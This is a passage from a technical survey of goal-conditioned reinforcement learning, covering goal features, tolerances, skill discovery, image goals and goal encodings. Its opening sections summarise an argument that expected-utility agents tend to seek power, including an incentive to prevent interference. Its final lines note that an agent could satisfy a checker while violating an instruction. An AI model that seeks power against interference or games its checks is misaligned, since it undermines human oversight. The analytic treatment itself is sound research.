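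Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a narrower claim, partly in reply to Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and an observer who knows almost nothing about its final goals. The observer treats all outcomes alike, rules out no set of preferences in advance, and assumes only that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. One situation gives more power than another if it makes a wider range of lotteries over outcomes available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome.

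If one situation offers every lottery that a second offers, and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the second's lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. For the case in Turner and colleagues' theorem, where the first contains only a relabelled copy of the second's lotteries, Tarsney proved only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the first.

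Tarsney also proved that, without further information about the agent's goals, no complete ranking of situations by power can predict its choices. For example, an agent facing eight possible outcomes might choose between two powers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other seven equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 30 per cent, leaving the others at 10 per cent each. An agent that wants exactly one outcome prefers the second, since the first gives it that outcome only about 14 per cent of the time. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first, which guarantees success, while the second leaves a 10 per cent risk of failure.

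The design of the goals can supply the missing information. An agent that must put the cup in one particular cell belongs to the first type, and one that must put it anywhere except cell 3 belongs to the second. Features also determine which extra lotteries are worth having. A working lamp adds lotteries over full states but none over the cup's cell, so it doesn't help an agent whose outcomes differ only in the cup's position. Tarsney's results therefore apply to feature-based goals if the outcomes are values of the goal features, but not if they are full states.

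Tarsney expects the theory to predict best when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Nearly every agent would find that chance attractive unless its other prospects were already very good or it had to give up a lot to pursue it. In a world of many competing agents, where nobody can come close to such power, the theory may predict little.

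To have absolute power over outcomes defined by the cup's cell, the arm only needs to be able to put the cup reliably in any of the eight cells. But it has that power only while nobody interferes with it, so the number of goal features doesn't limit how far the arm may have an incentive to go to prevent interference.

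## Hand-picked features, their range and their tolerance

The cup's row has eight cells, so its goals are easy to count. A robot moves through continuous space, so the designer determines the number of goals by choosing which coordinates to include, what range the goals cover, and how close the agent must come to a goal. These choices determine how much control a policy needs to earn all the available reward.

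### Counting goals in a continuous space

Suppose a robot must reach positions on a floor 10 metres by 10 metres. Cells 1 metre wide give 100 goals, or log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. Halving the width of the cells gives 400 goals and 8.64 bits, one bit more for each of the two dimensions. With several coordinates, where coordinate i has range Lᵢ and cell width wᵢ, the total is

Σ log₂(Lᵢ / wᵢ).

Only the ratio of range to cell width matters, so doubling both leaves the total unchanged. Precision also needs a limit. If the robot moved without noise and goals a micrometre apart counted as different, its position could carry as many bits as the designer liked.

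Most robotics tasks have no cells and accept any position within a distance ε of the goal, but the pass/fail bound still applies. For a policy that always succeeds, the bound is log₂(1/c), where c is again the rate at which the same outcomes would satisfy a random goal. With a tolerance of half a metre, each goal accepts a disc of at most 0.785 of the floor's 100 square metres. So c is at most 0.00785, and the policy conveys at least 6.99 bits. Halving the tolerance quarters the disc and adds 2 bits. With a tolerance of 3 metres, the bound is only about 1.82 bits, and a robot that stayed in the middle of the floor whatever its goal would succeed 28 per cent of the time.

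Range and tolerance leave some control unrewarded, just as omitted features do. The robot earns the same reward anywhere inside the disc, so if delay reduces the reward, the best policy stops at the near edge. The robot also gains nothing from being able to reach the corridor outside, unless a route through it is quicker.

### Torsos, boxes and pens

For walking robots, the usual goal feature is the position of the torso. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) gives Ant Maze as the archetype, in which a four-legged robot must reach given x- and y-coordinates. The same goals suit very different bodies. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a set of tasks for comparing training methods, includes mazes for a moving point, for the Ant with its 8 degrees of freedom and for a humanoid with 21. Although the humanoid has far more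 joints to control than the point, the same maze gives it no more positions to reach. Its joints are upstream features, which it must control well enough not to fall over.

For pushing and lifting, Plappert and colleagues use the object's three-dimensional position, with a tolerance of 5 cm. Their robot-hand tasks use the object's pose, which is its position and orientation. A block or an egg must be within 1 cm and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the target pose. Some variants ignore position and count only rotation, and the pen task ignores spin about the pen's long axis.

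The same arithmetic shows how much these definitions differ. The first two rows below assume, for illustration, that targets lie anywhere on a square 30 cm wide. The other rows assume that all orientations are equally likely targets and use a tolerance of 0.1 radians.

| Goal features and tolerance | Share of goals that one outcome satisfies | Bits guaranteed by constant success |
|---|---|---|
| Object position on the square, 5 cm | 8.7% | 3.5 |
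| Object position on the square, 1 cm | 0.35% | 8.2 |
| Rotation about one axis | 3.2% | 5.0 |
| Direction of a pen, ignoring spin | 0.25% | 8.6 |
| Full orientation | 0.0053% | 14.2 |

Under these assumptions, pushing a box to any requested spot takes barely more control than putting the cup in one of eight cells. Turning a block to any requested orientation takes four times as many bits. Ignoring the pen's spin removes about 5.6 bits, which is sensible because a pen works equally well however it is rolled.

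The policy may still have to control what the goal leaves out. In the rotation-only tasks, the goal omits the block's position, but the hand can't turn a block that it has dropped. The Farama Foundation, which distributes current versions of the arm tasks, describes one in which the arm hits a puck so that it "comes to rest on the desired goal". The goal specifies only the puck's position, but if the agent receives its reward at every step, the policy also has a reason to control the puck's speed, because the agent earns more reward if the puck stops on the target than if it slides through.

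### Restricting the features in skill discovery

Skill discovery has no outside goals, but the designer still has to decide which differences between outcomes count. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues introduced an influential method, DIAYN, in *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018). At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill code z at random and gives it to the policy. A second network, the discriminator, tries to work out the code from the states the agent visits. The policy's reward is

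log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q is the discriminator's estimate and p(z) is the probability of drawing that code. The average of this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between codes and states, with a learned q in place of the fixed Gaussian of goal-reaching reward.

With 50 equally likely codes, the reward can average at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. A discriminator that receives every joint angle can identify all 50 skills if the robot holds a different posture for each. Walking then cannot increase the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore let the discriminator receive a chosen function of the state, f(s), instead of the full state. This function plays the same role as the goal map φ, and the reward becomes a bound on control over f(s) alone.

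They tried this with the simulated Ant, using the position of its centre of mass as f(s). A higher-level controller that combined the learned skills to visit a series of places did better with these skills than with skills learned from the full state. This supports the restriction, but the test was also about position, so the designers had in effect chosen the feature that would matter later.

Sharma, Gu and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019). Their method, DADS, rewards skills whose next states are predictable given the skill but differ from those of other skills. Repeated runs of the same skill followed more similar paths when DADS predicted only the Ant's x- and y-coordinates than when it predicted the full state. A planner can chain such skills more reliably because their endpoints are more predictable. The researchers also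 gave DIAYN the same x-y restriction, which it needed to learn competitive navigation skills.

Position isn't always the right feature. Li, Blaes and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions*, trained a small four-legged robot on a mixture of recorded movements such as trotting, leaping and crawling. They note that the choice of features "depends on users' interest". The motion of the robot's body is enough to distinguish different ways of moving the body, but distinguishing gaits may also require features of the joints. They could use the richer features because a second reward kept the robot's movements close to the recordings. Without it, the robot could have satisfied the discriminator with arbitrary postures. A designer can prevent trivial differences by narrowing either the features or the movements that earn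 reward.

### Learning the range

A designer who has chosen the coordinates still has to guess how far the agent can get. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) presents a method that learns the range during training. It keeps the fixed Gaussian of Choi and colleagues but also adjusts the goal distribution, so the whole bound

H(G) + E[log q(G | φ(S_T))]

is subject to training, including the term H(G) that ordinary goal-conditioned training treats as a constant.

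The method draws goals uniformly from a box defined relative to the agent's starting position. One network outputs the centre and width of the box in each dimension, and another is the goal-conditioned policy. A larger box raises H(G), which is the logarithm of its volume. But if the box includes places the agent can't reach, the average distance between goal and outcome grows and the second term falls. The two networks train in turn. The policy trains on goals inside and just outside the current box, and then the first network adjusts the box to fit what the policy can reach.

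A one-dimensional example illustrates this trade-off. Suppose an agent can reach any point within 10 units of its start, and goes as far as it can when the goal lies beyond that. Enlarging the box up to a half-width of 10 adds entropy without causing misses. With a Gaussian of width σ = 1.75, the value for the lowest-level box in the paper's Ant tasks, the best half-width is about 12.6, so roughly a fifth of the goals are out of reach. With σ = 0.4, the value for the lowest-level policy in the same tasks, the best half-width would be about 10.6. The paper uses the larger σ for the box because a wider Gaussian penalises misses less, which allows the box to grow.

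To cover longer distances, the method stacks several such agents. The lowest level has up to 20 actions to reach its goal. The second level acts by choosing up to 10 goals for the lowest level, and a third level does the same for the second. Three levels can therefore span 2,000 actions, although no policy has to learn a sequence of more than 20 decisions.

In the largest test, the Ant had to reach goals in an area of 800 by 800 units. The paper compares this with published areas of 4 by 4 for DIAYN and 30 by 30 for DADS, which only partly covered its area. The new area is 40,000 times as large as DIAYN's and about 700 times as large as DADS's. At equal precision, those ratios would correspond to 15.3 and 9.5 bits.

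However, the paper's own tests did not all use the same precision. The goal threshold was 9.6 units in the 800-unit area and 2.4 units in a smaller 200-by-200 area. Range and tolerance both grew fourfold, so reaching every goal would guarantee about 11.1 bits in either area. The test in the larger area shows that the agent could travel much further, with the longest goals taking over 13 minutes of movement, but that area doesn't contain more goals that can be distinguished at its threshold.

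Several differences, including the stacked levels and much longer episodes, also confound the comparison with earlier work. A fairer test used small areas and a single level of skills. In that test, the new method learned to reach the goals, while the paper's versions of DIAYN, DADS and a third method did not. The paper's explanation is that a learned discriminator gives almost no guidance while the skills still overlap, because it assigns them all about the same probability. A fixed Gaussian rewards the agent for getting closer to its goal from the beginning. However, the new method needs a model of how the environment responds to actions.

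### Why velocity can stop the box from growing

In all these experiments, the learned goals were restricted to the torso's position, which means x and y for the Ant and x alone for the Half Cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves along a line. According to the paper, the method doesn't suit tasks such as running or flipping, where goals combine positions with velocities.

The difficulty comes from the shape of the box. Suppose an agent can reach positions from 0 to 10 metres at any velocity between −2 and 2 metres per second, but can reach positions from 10 to 12 metres only at a velocity above 1. If position is the only goal feature, the range can grow to 12 metres. If velocity is also a goal feature, extending the box to 12 metres adds every combination of the new positions with the old velocities, and three quarters of those combinations are impossible. The extension raises entropy by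 only log₂ 1.2, or 0.26 bits, and the missed goals may easily outweigh that gain. In that case the box stays at 10 metres, although the agent can go further.

Mazes cause the same problem even when position is the only feature. In an H-shaped maze, the agent started in the middle of the crossbar and never learned skills for leaving it. Any box that included part of the uprights would also have included the walls beside the crossbar.

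The agent doesn't lack control in either case. Position and velocity together can carry at least as much information about the agent's choices as position alone, so adding velocity can't lower E_φ. But it can lower the bound the method achieves, because a uniform distribution over a box fits the set of reachable goals poorly. Torso position is appealing in open terrain partly because its reachable set is close to a box.

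### Full states as goals, a few features in the score

Much recent work avoids choosing features for training. In OGBench, Park and colleagues define the goal as a complete state and train the agent to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible. They do this so that an agent can learn from recorded data without anyone specifying what the data are for. In the tests, however, each task has its own criterion for success, which in the mazes depends only on the agent's x-y position.

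The goal map φ therefore returns the whole state during training but only the features in the criterion during testing. A training goal for moving a cube also includes a position of the robot arm, without marking it as irrelevant to the score. The policy may use time and network capacity to match that position.

The benchmark also has "oraclerep" variants, in which the policy receives a short goal containing only the features relevant to the criterion. Park and colleagues say these variants make it easier to learn how to represent goals and may be useful for analysis, but their main results all use full-state goals. Vélez García and colleagues showed that shortening the goal this way can more than double success on manipulation tasks, where much of the state doesn't affect the score. Other recent methods learn how to weight the coordinates, or give each skill a single target variable.

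The range can grow quickly even when every goal feature has only two values, as it does in one family of OGBench tasks. A robot arm must press buttons on a board so that their colours match a target pattern. Each press switches the colour of that button and its immediate neighbours, as in the puzzle Lights Out. The table gives the number of colour patterns and the success rate of the best of six algorithms when they work from coordinates instead of images.

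| Board | Patterns | Bits if all are goals | Bits reachable from one start | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 512 | 9 | 9 | 95% |
| 4 × 4 | 65,536 | 16 | 12 | 26% |
| 4 × 5 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 | 14% |
| 4 × 6 | 16,777,216 | 24 | 24 | 12% |

On the 4 × 4 board, many combinations of presses cancel out, and only one pattern in sixteen is reachable from any given start. If a designer drew goals at random from all the patterns, 15 out of 16 would be impossible, and the designer wouldn't notice anything wrong with the range. The success rates come from five test goals per board, so they don't show how much of the full range the agents control. Larger boards also need longer sequences of presses, which probably explains some of the decline.

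### One output for every goal

Matthews and colleagues went back to a finite list of goals. Their method, LEO (Learning Everything all at Once), uses a network that takes only the state as input and has a separate set of outputs for each goal. After every step, the program computes the reward for every goal and updates all the outputs together. To pursue a goal, the agent uses that goal's outputs.

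With 512 goals, LEO trained 34 per cent slower than a network that learned about one goal at a time. Repeating each step separately for every goal would have been 264 times slower than LEO. LEO's shared network must divide its capacity among all the goals, and it did worse than ordinary methods on some easy ones. Pairing it with an ordinary goal-conditioned network largely removed this weakness.

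The 512 goals are for Craftax, a game based on Crafter with a new world in every episode. Full-state goals would be useless there because the agent never encounters the same state twice. Each goal is instead a condition, such as holding a certain number of items, standing beside a certain kind of block, owning a tool or reaching a level of the dungeon. The precision varies with the quantity. For wood, each number from 1 to 9 is a separate goal, but the numbers from 10 to 99 are grouped into bands of five, so wood accounts for 27 goals instead of 99.

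These goals overlap, unlike the cells of a grid. An agent with three pieces of wood and a tree on its left satisfies at least two of them at once. Succeeding every time on each of the 512 goals would therefore guarantee less than the 9 bits that 512 mutually exclusive goals would give.

The range also went far beyond what the agents could do. After a billion steps of training, the version of the paired method built on a single value-learning algorithm collected 10 to 14 pieces of wood in 90 per cent of attempts, 15 to 19 in 7 per cent, and never more. To avoid wasting episodes, the program set only goals that the agent had already met at least once, perhaps by accident. Like the learned box, this rule adapts the goal distribution to what the agent can reach, but it works for goals of any shape because it doesn't need a geometric space to expand in.

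Matthews and colleagues also applied LEO to the Ant's maze, where the goals are continuous, by replacing each goal with the nearest point on a grid laid over the plane. Tolerance makes this possible. On a grid with spacing w, the nearest point is at most w/√2 from the true goal. If that distance plus the agent's own error is below ε, reaching the grid point also counts as reaching the goal. LEO beat every other method in the smaller maze and performed about as well as the best of them in the larger one.

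The approach depends on having few coordinates. In a k-dimensional grid with spacing w, a goal may be as far as w√k/2 from the nearest grid point. If each coordinate has a range of 10 metres and the tolerance is half a metre, even an agent that reaches grid points exactly needs about 200 of them in two dimensions, 5,200 in three and 216 million in six. Matthews and colleagues accept that their method won't scale to continuous goals in many dimensions. The small camera images in OGBench have 12,288 dimensions, from 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each.

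## Image goals and learned goal representations

Nobody can pick out by hand which of an image's 12,288 pixel values matter. A designer can avoid the choice by showing the agent a picture of the desired result and rewarding it for making the camera's view match. But the picture also includes many details that the person who took it didn't care about, and it leaves out everything beyond the frame.

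### What a matching picture requires

Suppose a camera over the table-top world captures the gripper, the cup and the lamp, but not the blind. There are 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 possible pictures, and each fits two states, blind up and blind down. If success means an exact match, E_φ is 7 bits, compared with 3 bits for the cup alone. A person who wants the cup in cell 3 has to photograph it there, and the photograph also shows the gripper's position and whether the lamp is on. If training draws all 128 pictures equally often, a policy that always places the cup correctly, but leaves the gripper above it and never touches the lamp, matches the goal picture only one time in sixteen.

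Controlling the blind adds nothing to the agent's empowerment unless the blind changes the image. If raising it lets daylight onto the table, the blind becomes an upstream feature, and the agent has to set it to match the brightness of the goal image. Clouds also change the brightness, and the agent can't control them, so a goal photographed in sunshine may be unreachable on a dull day.

Exact matches are rare with a real camera. The obvious substitute is a reward equal to minus the squared difference between the two images, summed over all pixels. This is the Gaussian reward with every pixel as a goal feature, and it weights each object by how much of the image it changes. Take a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, in which the cup covers 40 pixels and is 0.5 darker than the table. A misplaced cup changes 80 pixels, 40 where it is and 40 where it should be, for a penalty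 of 80 × 0.25 = 20. If the lamp brightens every pixel by 0.1, the penalty for leaving it in the wrong position is 4,096 × 0.01, or about 41, which is about twice the penalty for the cup. The reward also gives the agent little guidance, because a cup one cell from its target is penalised as much as a cup seven cells away.

Unwanted detail can also enter a goal image when a person makes it. *RT-Sketch* (2024), which trained robots to follow hand-drawn goals, calls goal images over-specified compared with sketches and language. In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026), a robot pushed objects around a cluttered table, and a policy given simple visual prompts consistently outperformed one given goal images. To make a goal image, a person first had to perform the task and could easily nudge neighbouring objects. The paper suggests that these accidental shifts distracted the policy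 from the target object, although it did not test that explanation separately.

### The goal map and the goal encoding

The goal map φ defines only the reward. A separate function, the goal encoding η, turns the goal into an input for the policy π(a | s, η(g)). The two functions are usually the same when goals are hand-picked coordinates, but they often differ when goals are images. A designer might give the policy a whole photograph as input but compute the reward from the cup's position alone.

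Shortening φ changes what the agent is rewarded for, while shortening η doesn't change the reward but may keep the policy from distinguishing some goals. The table shows this for goals that specify a cell for the cup and a setting for the lamp, with all 16 combinations equally likely.

| Reward depends on (φ) | Policy receives (η) | Best success rate | Bits from goal to goal features |
|---|---|---|---|
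| Cup and lamp | Cup and lamp | 100% | 4 |
| Cup and lamp | Cup only | 50% | 3 |
| Cup only | Cup and lamp | 100% | 3 |

In the second row, the agent still loses reward when the lamp's setting is wrong, but it can only guess which setting the goal requires. In the third row, the policy receives the lamp's setting but gains no reward by using it.

An encoding can also matter without merging any goals, because some forms of the same information are easier for a network to learn from. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) compared pictures and text as goal inputs to a robot policy that had to complete chains of one to five tasks. The policy did better with pictures at every chain length. When image-editing models produced the pictures, success depended on whether the picture showed the requested change, not on how photographic it looked.

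### Distances in an autoencoder's latent space

The early attempts to improve on pixel distance learned the goal map from data. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder e compresses each picture into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the picture from them. Their reward was

r(s, g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖,

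so e served as the goal map. The policy also received e(s) and e(g) in place of the two pictures, which makes this a method that learns the goal map and the goal encoding with the same network.

In simulated pushing, with only the reward changed, the agent learned faster from latent distance than from pixel error. On a real robot arm, the complete method left a puck 4.5 cm from its target on average over 15 trials, compared with 14.9 cm for hindsight relabelling with pixel error. This comparison is less informative about the reward because the policies also received different inputs. An image stays the same size however many objects it contains, and the method, trained only on scenes with two pucks, also coped with scenes containing one or none.

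An autoencoder, however, is trained to rebuild the picture, so it keeps whatever helps with that, whether or not the agent can control it. In the grey image above, if the lamp is on half the time and the cup is equally likely to be in each cell, recording the lamp's setting removes about 10.2 units of squared error from the rebuilt picture, while recording the cup's exact position removes about 8.8. An autoencoder with a small code might therefore encode the lamp, which takes one bit, before the cup, which takes three, and the reward would then give the lamp the same priority.

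Nair and colleagues' agent also set its own practice goals by drawing random codes from the latent space. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that this assumes the agent can reach every scene in its data at any time. If the data include a red cup on some days and a blue cup on others, the agent may spend an episode trying to turn a red cup blue. A later version draws goals that suit the scene in front of the agent, which *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) describes as a partial remedy.

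### A discriminator as the reward

*Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) learns a goal map that does depend on control. Its method, DISCERN, starts from the same lower bound on mutual information as goal-reaching reward, but trains q instead of fixing it. The policy receives a goal image and acts for a fixed number of steps. A discriminator network then receives the final image and has to pick out the goal from among K decoys, which are other images from the agent's past.

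The discriminator turns every picture into a vector of length 1. Write ℓ_g for the similarity (the cosine of the angle) between the vectors of the final picture and the goal, and ℓ_k for its similarity to decoy k. The probability assigned to the true goal is

q(g | s_T) = exp(βℓ_g) / (exp(βℓ_g) + Σ exp(βℓ_k)),

where β sets how sharply the probabilities respond to similarity. Training raises this probability, and the policy's reward is ℓ_g, or zero if ℓ_g is negative.

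A policy that consistently swaps its goals can't fool this kind of discriminator, although it could fool a more flexible learned q. The same network encodes the final picture and all the candidates. If the goal is picture A but the policy produces picture B, and B is one of the decoys, the final picture has a similarity of 1 with B. No candidate can score higher, so the discriminator can't favour A.

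Features that don't vary with the goal don't help the discriminator identify it. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, the trained agent matched the submarine's position in the goal image and ignored the fish, which the player doesn't directly control. It reached a large fraction of the goals in Seaquest and in Montezuma's Revenge, where reaching a goal meant coming within 10 per cent of the playable range on each axis. Agents trained with pixel distance or an autoencoder did not learn to reach goals reliably in either game.

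The same property removed some features that an agent could have learned to control. In one task, the agent moves a cart with a pole hinged on top, and the goal picture shows a target cart position and pole angle. DISCERN learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. A skilled policy can influence the pole by moving the cart, but until the policy learns to do this, the pole's angle carries little information about the goal, so the discriminator gives the policy little reward for improving it. In a three-dimensional maze, the agent matched the position of the walls and horizon in the goal picture, but not the place where the picture was taken.

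### Learned variances

Choi and colleagues studied a much simpler learned goal map, which makes the same tendency easier to examine. They kept the Gaussian q of goal-reaching reward, centred on the achieved state, but gave each coordinate i its own width σᵢ and learned the widths during training:

log q(g | s) = −Σ [(gᵢ − sᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) + log σᵢ] + constant.

For a given policy, the bound is tightest when σᵢ² equals the average squared error on coordinate i, so the width σᵢ settles near the policy's typical error on that coordinate. The reward divides squared errors by 2σᵢ², so it penalises a given error more heavily on coordinates where the policy is usually accurate. The function φ still returns every coordinate, but one with a very large width has almost no effect on the reward.

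The test world contains a point that moves between −1.5 and 1.5 along each of two axes. A random wind pushes the point along the second axis at every step. The learned widths were 0.368 for the calm coordinate and 1.648 for the windy one, so the same squared error is penalized about 20 times as heavily on the calm axis. Two points picked at random between −1.5 and 1.5 have a root-mean-square distance of 1.22, so a typical error of 1.648 would mean the agent had practically no control over the windy coordinate.

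The learned widths keep errors caused by the wind from dominating the penalty. If both coordinates had the same weight and typical errors equalled these widths, the windy coordinate would account for 95 per cent of the penalty, although the agent can do nothing about the wind. In a ten-dimensional version, where the wind grew stronger from one axis to the next, the agent with learned widths reached its goals on the calm axis sooner than an agent with fixed, equal widths.

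But the width depends only on how far the policy misses, so it is the same whether control is impossible or merely unlearned. Suppose the goal features are the cup's position and the height of a blind with 16 settings. The agent currently misses by about half a cell with the cup and by 5 settings with the blind, because the blind's cord is awkward to grip. Spending more of each episode on the cord would cut the blind's error from 5 to 4 but raise the cup's error from 0.5 to 1.

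With equal weights, the change is a net improvement, since it removes 9 units of squared error and adds 0.75. With learned widths, the gain from the blind is 9 / (2 × 25) = 0.18 and the loss from the cup is 0.75 / (2 × 0.25) = 1.5, so the agent does better by leaving the cord alone. It then gets less practice with the cord, the blind's width stays large, and the cup's width shrinks as the agent perfects that skill. Training narrows the rewarded control towards what the agent already finds easy, even though E_φ itself is unchanged. This is a reasonable way to raise the bound on mutual information, because precision with the cup carries more bits, but it is a poor result for a designer who wanted both.

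The narrowing is partial. At the fitted widths, cutting the error on either coordinate by a tenth raises the objective by the same amount, so the agent would still get better at controlling the blind if it could practise that without losing accuracy on the cup.

Choi and colleagues also learned the centre of the Gaussian, using a matrix A to turn observations into goal features. Given scrambled coordinates, the method recovered the two underlying directions of movement, but only up to rotation and reflection. An agent sent to the top right might therefore go to the bottom left. Like swapped goals, this is harmless only in skill discovery. Replacing the matrix with a neural network makes the goal map more flexible but less stable. With 20 skills, a network could identify the skill with over 90 per cent accuracy and still divide the plane into jagged regions, because it had fitted the almost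 random movements of an untrained policy.

### A theorem about the policy's view of the state

So far, compressing the goal has sometimes helped. In *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025) proved a result about how the policy represents its current situation. The result could seem to favour keeping all the information, but it doesn't concern the goal map or the goal encoding.

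Their agent's encoder f turns an observation o into a representation, and its policy chooses actions from that representation and a skill code. The researchers measure empowerment over the full observation at the end of the skill, even if f discards part of it. An encoder keeps a sufficient statistic if the full observation adds nothing to a prediction of the next observation once the representation and the action are known. The theorem states that no encoder gives higher average empowerment than one that keeps a sufficient statistic.

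The proof has three steps. First, an encoder that discards too much merges starting situations in which the same skill has different results. Because mutual information is convex in the channel, the merged situations carry at most the average of the information that each would carry separately. Second, a policy with access to the sufficient statistic can choose actions with the same probabilities as the less informed policy, so it can do at least as well. Third, the best policy with that access may do better. The windy ring of eight cells is an extreme case, because a policy without information about where the cup landed has no control over where the cup ends up.

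A sufficient statistic can leave out noise that predicts nothing, such as camera flicker, but it must include the lamp's setting, which helps to predict the next picture, even if every goal concerns the cup. This requirement applies only to the policy's input, so the theorem is no reason to include the lamp in φ.

In the experiments, the encoder and the skills were trained together to maximise empowerment. The results in the table are estimates of a lower bound on the mutual information, converted to bits.

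| What the agent observes | Learned encoder | Fixed random encoder | No encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its position in a room | 11.5 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| Its position and two random numbers | 11.0 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| A picture of the room | 8.2 | 3.5 | not tested |
| A picture with a noisy background | 6.8 | 2.7 | not tested |
| A picture with an object to push | 9.2 | 5.2 | not tested |

In the second row, the learned encoder beat the unaltered observation by more than 4 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about the best policies available with each encoder, while the table shows results for the policies that training found. Levy and colleagues suggest that the learned encoder helped by separating observations that lie close together but call for different actions. Their method needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, and they tested it only in worlds with few underlying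 dimensions.

### Do better goal encodings help?

Two recent papers tested the goal encoding without changing the goal map. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) encode a goal by the number of steps needed to reach it from every other state. In the table-top world, each goal arrangement would become a list of 256 step counts. They proved that this list contains enough information for an optimal policy, and that two pictures of the same underlying state get the same list even if their noise differs. The encoding removes only this kind of noise. A picture with the lamp on and one with the lamp off get different lists, because working the switch takes a step.

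Real tasks have too many states to list, so the practical version trains one network on states and another on goals so that the product of their outputs estimates the distance between state and goal. It uses the goal network's output as the encoding. On 13 OGBench tasks with coordinates as input, one algorithm's average success rate was 41 per cent with this encoding and 34 per cent with the raw goal. Four other learned encodings gave between 9 and 35 per cent, and three of them did worse than the raw goal. The gain was largest in manipulation, where success at arranging two cubes rose from 35 to 60 per cent. In a task where the Ant dribbles a football, success fell from 47 to 31 per cent.

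With camera images, the new encoding matched or beat the raw goal picture on five of seven tasks. On the other two, both button puzzles, success fell from 22 and 65 per cent with the raw picture to zero with the encoding. The encoding's average over all seven tasks was 30 per cent, compared with 38 for the raw picture. Park and colleagues traced the failure to how the network combines its inputs. A policy can stack a raw goal picture on the current picture and compare them pixel by pixel from the first layer, whereas an encoded goal enters the network later. When they fed the raw goal picture in later, success on both puzzles also fell to zero.

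In a simple version of the button puzzle, the agent also learned much faster with exact distances than with the original board patterns. Both forms distinguish all the goals, so the benefit came from making the information easier to use. But the distances described the agent's current state as well as its goal, so it is unclear which of the two changes helped.

In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned goal encoding with exact distances, measured as the number of steps between maze cells, which a standard search can compute. They tested nine combinations of maze, robot body and algorithm. The exact distances did better in two, by 6.4 and 19.5 percentage points, and worse in one, by 8.2 points. The other six showed no clear difference.

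They then corrupted the exact distances in the large Ant maze. The strongest corruption of long distances left nearby goals in the right order but ranked the most distant ones roughly in reverse, yet it lowered the success rate by only 5 or 6 points. Finally, they replaced the distances with a fixed list of random numbers for each cell, and also tried adding such lists to the agent's description of its own state. The table gives success rates for one algorithm in that maze.

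| Change to the policy's inputs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (raw goal and raw state) | 15.7% |
| Goal encoded by learned distances | 32.2% |
| Goal encoded by exact distances | 30.0% |
| Goal encoded by a random code for its cell | 31.9% |
| Random code for the agent's own cell added to the state | 71.5% |
| Waves of the agent's coordinates added to the state, raw goal | 71.0% |
| The same waves, goal encoded by learned distances | 83.9% |

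The "waves" are sines and cosines of the agent's x- and y-coordinates. They make nearby positions easier for a network to tell apart and don't require a map. Sakib and colleagues conclude that these agents use little more than the goal's identity, and that the bottleneck is the description of the agent's own state.

All states in the same cell share a random code, so the code omits the Ant's joint angles, which the raw goal includes but the success test ignores. That omission may explain why even a random code doubled the raw goal's success rate. If so, success in this maze depended on what the encoding left out rather than on how accurately it described distances.

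The conclusion also depends on how the network processes the goal. In most of the tests, the policy received the state and the goal as a single list of numbers. When Sakib and colleagues instead used an attention mechanism, which lets the current state determine which parts of the goal encoding to use, exact distances raised success to 63.2 per cent, while learned distances raised it to only 36.1 per cent. Better distances can evidently help a policy that is able to use them. However, each setting had only two to eight training runs, and many of the null results do not rule out a true difference of 7 points or more.

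These tests all used mazes with coordinates as input, and the benefits of the state codes didn't carry over to manipulation, where Park and colleagues had found their largest gains. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) compared encodings on cube tasks and found that one trained to help the policy choose actions did better than one trained to estimate distance or value. Its advantage was clearest with camera images. An autoencoder helped less because it had to keep everything needed to rebuild the goal, including details that didn't affect what the arm should do.

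## Language instructions and the checks that score them

The instruction "Put the cup by the lamp" concerns only the cup's position, whereas a photograph of the same result would include everything in the frame. Training also needs a checker, a test, program or model that decides whether the agent carried out the instruction. The reward depends on the features the checker examines, which may differ from those the instruction mentions.

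### Sets of acceptable outcomes

We can treat an instruction as the set of final states that would satisfy it. Suppose the instruction is to put the cup by the lamp, the lamp stands behind cell 6 of the table-top world, and "by" means at most one cell away. The cup must then be in cell 5, 6 or 7, but the gripper, the lamp's setting and the blind can vary freely, so 3 × 8 × 2 × 2 = 96 of the 256 states are acceptable. The meaning of "by" determines how close the cup must be, as the tolerance does in a coordinate goal.

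| Instruction | Acceptable final states |
|---|---|
| "Put the cup in cell 6" | 32 |
| "Put the cup by the lamp" (within one cell) | 96 |
| "Put the cup by the lamp" (within two cells) | 160 |
| "Put the cup by the lamp without touching the blind" (within one cell) | 48 |

The last instruction adds the blind to the goal features. Its count assumes that the blind must end where it started, which halves the 96 states. An agent could meet that condition but violate the wording by raising the blind and lowering it again. Only a checker that follows the whole episode would detect this.

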